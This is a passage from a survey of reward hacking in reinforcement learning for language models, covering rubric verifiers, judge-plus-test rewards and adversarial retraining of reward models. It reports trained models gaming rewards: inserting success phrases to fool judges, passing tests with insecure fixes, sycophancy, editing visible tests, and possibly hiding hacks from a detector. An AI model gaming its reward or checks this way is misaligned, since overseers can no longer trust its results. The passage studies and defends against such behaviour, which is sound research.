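If similar judges share their errors, a designer can combine signals that measure different things. A rubric seems to do this within a single reward. It lists separate requirements for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model verifier checks which requirements the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of requirements met.

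In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers examined the rubric requirements that the verifier had newly credited. On medical questions with the weak verifier, the share of these that all three panel models rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

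The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both verifiers made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For example, they credited answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or merely touched on the right topic. The two verifiers could still make these mistakes on different answers, but the pattern gives little reason to expect much protection from adding a second verifier.

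A stronger verifier also could not make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4 percent when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. As training went on, answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

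Using the strong verifier instead of the weak one roughly halved the decline in overall quality. But asking the same models a broader question exposed a failure that more judges with the same rubric would probably have missed. This evidence is limited because language models also gave the broader verdicts and the researchers ran each setting only once.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They measure how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when shown the rubric. With the weak verifier, this resemblance stopped growing at about the time the panel's rubric score peaked, so it was a useful signal to stop training. With the strong verifier, it kept growing to the end, even though the panel preferred the original policy when judging without the rubric, so the measure seems to miss the same problems that the rubric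 misses.

Two recent models combine a learned judge with a program that checks the result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A language model scores each prediction on five qualities, and for part of the data a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. Both signals have a maximum of 25 points, and the team mixes them at nine to one in favor of the judge. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, which raised the judge's score but had no effect on the program's.

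But the program has little influence. If the ratio works as a weighted average, a wrong prediction that gets 25 points from the judge and zero from the program scores 22.5, while a correct one that gets 20 from the judge and 25 from the program scores 20.5. The team therefore also instructs the judge to demand an exact match where the output is predictable, and removes everything except the prediction before the judge sees it.

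The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a second signal as a veto. Code that the model writes must first pass tests in a separate environment, which keeps the model from tampering with the test setup. A judge model then reads the submissions that passed, together with the tests, and any that it classifies as a successful hack get zero reward. Like the minimum, this rule gives a high reward only when both signals are favorable. It also has the minimum's weakness, since a correct solution gets no reward if the judge mistakes it for a hack. A hack that the judge misses keeps its full reward, so training could also teach the model to hide its hacks.

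In describing their reward designs, neither the Qwen Team nor Reflection measures how much the second signal helps. The Qwen Team credits the program with reducing reward hacking, but it compares the full design only with two other judge-based rewards, under which models learned slowly or barely at all. Those comparisons don't isolate the program's effect. Reflection describes its judge without comparing it to training on tests alone. The security company Gray Swan tested the finished Beam model and found that in 6 of 44 episodes it adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests. That result doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without the judge.

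## Training reward models on the answers that fool them

Combining reward models does not fix the flaws in each one. Counterexample resistance is meant to remove those flaws by retraining a reward model on the bad answers that fooled it. If the labels come from outside the ensemble, this can correct even an error that every member shares, but someone must first find the bad answer and recognize that it is bad.

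### What counts as a counterexample

A counterexample is a bad response with a high score, but a score is high only relative to others. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore define a successful attack on a pair of responses to the same prompt. If $r$ is the reward model's score and $r^*$ is true quality, the attack succeeds when

$$r(y) > r(y') \quad \text{while} \quad r^*(y) < r^*(y')$$

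Two responses of nearly equal quality can meet this test by chance, so the researchers add a stricter test in experiments with a gold model. The reward model must score $y$ above the average ordinary response, and the gold model must score it almost two standard deviations below.

The classic adversarial example for an image classifier is a picture changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the original picture's label still applies. A policy trained against a reward model, however, can write anything. A counterexample it finds need not resemble any earlier response, so there may be no existing label to copy.

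Bukharin and colleagues tried an older attack that swaps words for synonyms. It passed the loose test on 19 percent of held-out prompts and the strict test on none. Their own method, Adv-RM, passed both tests on every prompt.

Small edits can still fool a reward model if the attacker makes enough of them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, allowed up to 512 rounds of edits to answers that people had rejected. With word swaps suggested by a language model, 99 percent of the rejected answers eventually outscored the preferred one, after about 49 rounds on average. When fewer rounds were allowed, the same reward models looked more robust than they were.

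### How Adv-RM works

Adv-RM needs two reward models: the target $r_1$ and a second model $r_2$ that helps to identify bad answers. Their scores are on a common scale, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A language model then trains by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target likes and the second model dislikes. Its reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}}(y) = \begin{cases} r_1(y) - \lambda\, r_2(y) & \text{if } r_1(y) > T \\ r_1(y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

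The threshold $T$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer scoring below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it.

The researchers set $\lambda$ to around 10 because, with equal weights, the search can favor an answer that both models rate above average and that may well be good. In an invented example, one answer scores 4 on the target and 0.5 on the second model, while another scores 1 and −2. With equal weights, the first answer earns 3.5 and the second earns 3, so the search favors the first. With $\lambda$ at 10, the first earns −1 and the second earns 21, so the search favors the second. In the experiments, using equal weights cut the strict success rate from 93 to 16 percent, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

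A filter then keeps only answers that exceed the threshold and have an unusually large weighted difference between the two scores. Each one becomes the rejected answer in a new comparison, and the preferred answer is an ordinary one that the target scores above average. Nobody checks these labels by hand. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded.

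They also attacked three leading published reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method produced them. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the answer with the higher reward was worse.

| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Rewards repeating the prompt |
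| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Rewards gibberish inside a long text |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Rewards missing punctuation |

Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the counterexamples may also fool model judges, which would explain the 24 percent. That judge and the reward model both belong to the Llama family, so they may make the same mistakes, but the experiment did not test this.

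Retraining helped most with stability. In experiments using reward models built from human preferences, policies trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model. Language models and another reward model, rather than people, graded these runs. In a separate experiment with a gold model, peak quality rose only a little.

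Adv-RM also gave more stable training than two ensembles, one that averaged its members' scores and one that also subtracted their standard deviation. A simpler method came closer to matching Adv-RM. It trains the reward model to reject irrelevant text by adding randomly chosen answers from other prompts to the training data. Some of Adv-RM's benefit may therefore come from showing the reward model obviously bad answers, rather than from searching for its particular flaws.

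Two rounds of Adv-RM raise the compute used for training from 224 GPU-hours to 672. Ordinary training took 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, and each round adds 192 to train the attacker and 32 to retrain the reward model. The total seems to leave out the compute for the second reward model. Using many more than 1,000 counterexamples made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the examples are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them.

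### When disagreement points to a bad answer

Adv-RM treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of a bad answer, and variance penalties rely on the same idea during policy training. Bukharin and colleagues tested this by training two reward models on a gold model's labels and comparing their disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, so disagreement barely predicted quality, but it was −0.70 on answers from Adv-RM's attacker, where greater disagreement usually meant a worse answer.

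The target gave both sets of answers similar scores, so differences in disagreement among the attacker's answers must have come mostly from the second model, whose low scores were usually right. But the attacker had been trained to produce this pattern, so the correlation may be weaker for high-disagreement answers found in other ways. The paper also uses one symbol for both the plain gap and the weighted difference, so it is unclear what the two correlations measure.

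Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement among reward models throughout training adds noise. Coste and colleagues got gains from a variance penalty, but both findings may hold, because heavy optimization can move a policy toward answers where the disagreement is strong enough to be informative.

### Other ways to find and use bad answers

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model itself to guide the search for answers that fool it. A policy trained on reversed preferences proposes the five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the method picks the one that most raises the reward model's score, while also giving some weight to fluency. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. Searching with a normal policy and aiming for the lowest score finds good answers that the reward model underrates,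 which Adv-RM does not look for. The method labels each answer good or bad according to which kind of policy wrote it.

In one of their examples, a user asks how to cause an economic panic with a cyberattack. The reward model gave a score of 2.08 to an answer that explained how, and −1.21 to a refusal with odd capitals and misspellings.

The researchers generated such variants for the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best, because earlier work had found these pairs especially influential. They kept the variants that reversed the ranking, then retrained from scratch. The new reward models were on average more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capitalized words. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on another. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these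 drops could be due to chance.

Tamber and colleagues used attacks closer to those on images, which let them reuse existing labels. A rejected answer with a few words changed is still a rejected answer, and inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer should not raise its score. They combined training on four kinds of changes: typing errors, token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, small shifts in the numbers that represent each token, and inserted sentences. The combination cut the success rate of typing-error attacks from 93 to 63 percent and of gradient-guided swaps from 95 to 65 percent. Swaps suggested by a language model still succeeded 97 percent of the time, although they needed about 83 rounds of edits instead of 49.

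The effect on policies was small. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a language model judge preferred the policy trained on the medium-strength hardened reward model in 46.3 percent of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 42.6 percent. The rest were ties. Policies trained on the hardened models also tended to stay closer to their starting point.

The policy itself can also supply answers that fool the reward model. In iterated training, the policy writes new answers, a labeler compares them, the reward model retrains on the comparisons, and the policy trains again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeler. Each round covers the kinds of answers that the previous round's optimization produced, although no step searches specifically for counterexamples.

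Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, perhaps partly because it gave the reward model more data. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also helped, while policies that continued from an overoptimized one often failed to recover. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, quality collapsed in the first round but held up much better in the fourth. Gains faded after three rounds, which fits the logarithmic growth that Gao and colleagues had estimated. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds.

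Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a detector beside it. A policy called the Hacker learns to earn high scores without the detector noticing. The detector, called the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. The two train against each other. The Auditor then stays fixed while an ordinary policy trains on the reward

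$$r_{\text{gated}}(y) = r(y)\, A(y)^{\gamma}$$

When $\gamma$ is 2, an answer with an $A$ of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with an $A$ of 0.21 keeps about 4 percent.

Beigi and colleagues compared their method with several others on three kinds of reward hacking. In one comparison, they retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, which separates the benefit of better counterexamples from that of the Auditor. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting the tests instead of solving the coding problem.

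| Training method | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Single reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Retraining on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

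Adv-RM reduced hacking only slightly more than the ensemble did, but it preserved more helpfulness. Retraining on the Hacker's answers reduced hacking further, so the choice of counterexamples matters. The Auditor did best, though gaming was still almost five times as common as in the starting model. The inventors ran these comparisons themselves. The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's activations.

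### What has to be true for the repair to work

Training a reward model on counterexamples protects against reward hacking only if the search finds the flaws the policy would find, the labels are correct, retraining introduces no new flaws, and the original flaw is in a learned component.

Adv-RM's attacker has a different objective from an ordinary policy. The attacker gets little reward for an answer that fools both reward models. With $\lambda$ at 10, an answer that scores 2 on each gets −18. An ordinary policy can still exploit that answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and Beigi and colleagues blame it for Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy and code gaming. The search may also have stopped succeeding by the end of the second round because the only flaws left were ones that both reward models shared.

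The attacker's answers can also be more extreme than a policy's. When Bukharin and colleagues deliberately overoptimized a policy, it often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting, whereas Adv-RM produced answers with repeated prompts and missing punctuation. Retraining the reward model on Adv-RM's answers still made policy training more stable, so it presumably helps with some milder flaws too, but it may not help with very different ones. Beigi and colleagues' defense cut code gaming from 61 to 20 percent when they trained it on code, but only to 48 percent when they trained it on sycophancy.

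A failed attack shows only that the reward model resists that attack. Adv-RM searches natural language, while Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched outside it in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. In one version, they passed a policy's output through a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary before the reward model scored it. The reward model ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark gave the trained policy's gibberish an average of 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. All 800 gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

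Random gibberish averaged −3.4, so finding the flaw takes a determined search. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the reward model on the strings it turned up. A policy with a KL penalty would almost never write such strings, so this weakness may matter little in ordinary training, but it still shows how much a search limited to readable text can miss.

Another weakness is that some training labels may be wrong. If Adv-RM's training pairs resembled its attacks on the two Nemotron models, people would not confirm about a fifth of the labels. Some of those pairs would be ties, which are less harmful than reversed labels. People can also confirm a wrong label, for example by preferring an answer because it is longer.

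Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, remove the outside judge. Their reward model retrains on the policy's answers, treating an answer as good if it scores above the model's own estimate of the average for that prompt and as bad if it scores below. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 percent. But a counterexample by definition scores above average, so this method would label it as good and could strengthen the mistake. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly warns that a policy and evaluator trained together can settle into shared errors, and advises tying their training to outside preferences.

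Even when the labels are correct, the repair may not last. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) paired answers that used known exploits with preferred answers and trained a new reward model on the pairs. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons. A policy trained on it first improved on the MindEval benchmark, then got worse while the reward kept rising. Most of its exploits differed from those in the first run. They may have existed all along, with the policy turning to them once the easier ones stopped raising the reward.

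Some flaws also persist despite years of work to fix them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five strong reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found new biases related to the styles of particular models and the order of answers.

This kind of training can also make a model worse. When Pathmanathan and Huang updated an existing reward model on only the new examples, instead of retraining it on all the data, its accuracy fell from 68.8 to 51.5 percent, barely better than guessing. Tamber and colleagues found that training search-ranking models to resist inserted text made them slightly easier to fool with typing errors.

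Finally, the flaw may lie outside any learned component. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a deliberately flawed training setup in which a model earns reward for passing programming tests that it can see and, in half of the problems, edit. Because the tests determine the reward, there is no learned judge to retrain when the model rewrites them.
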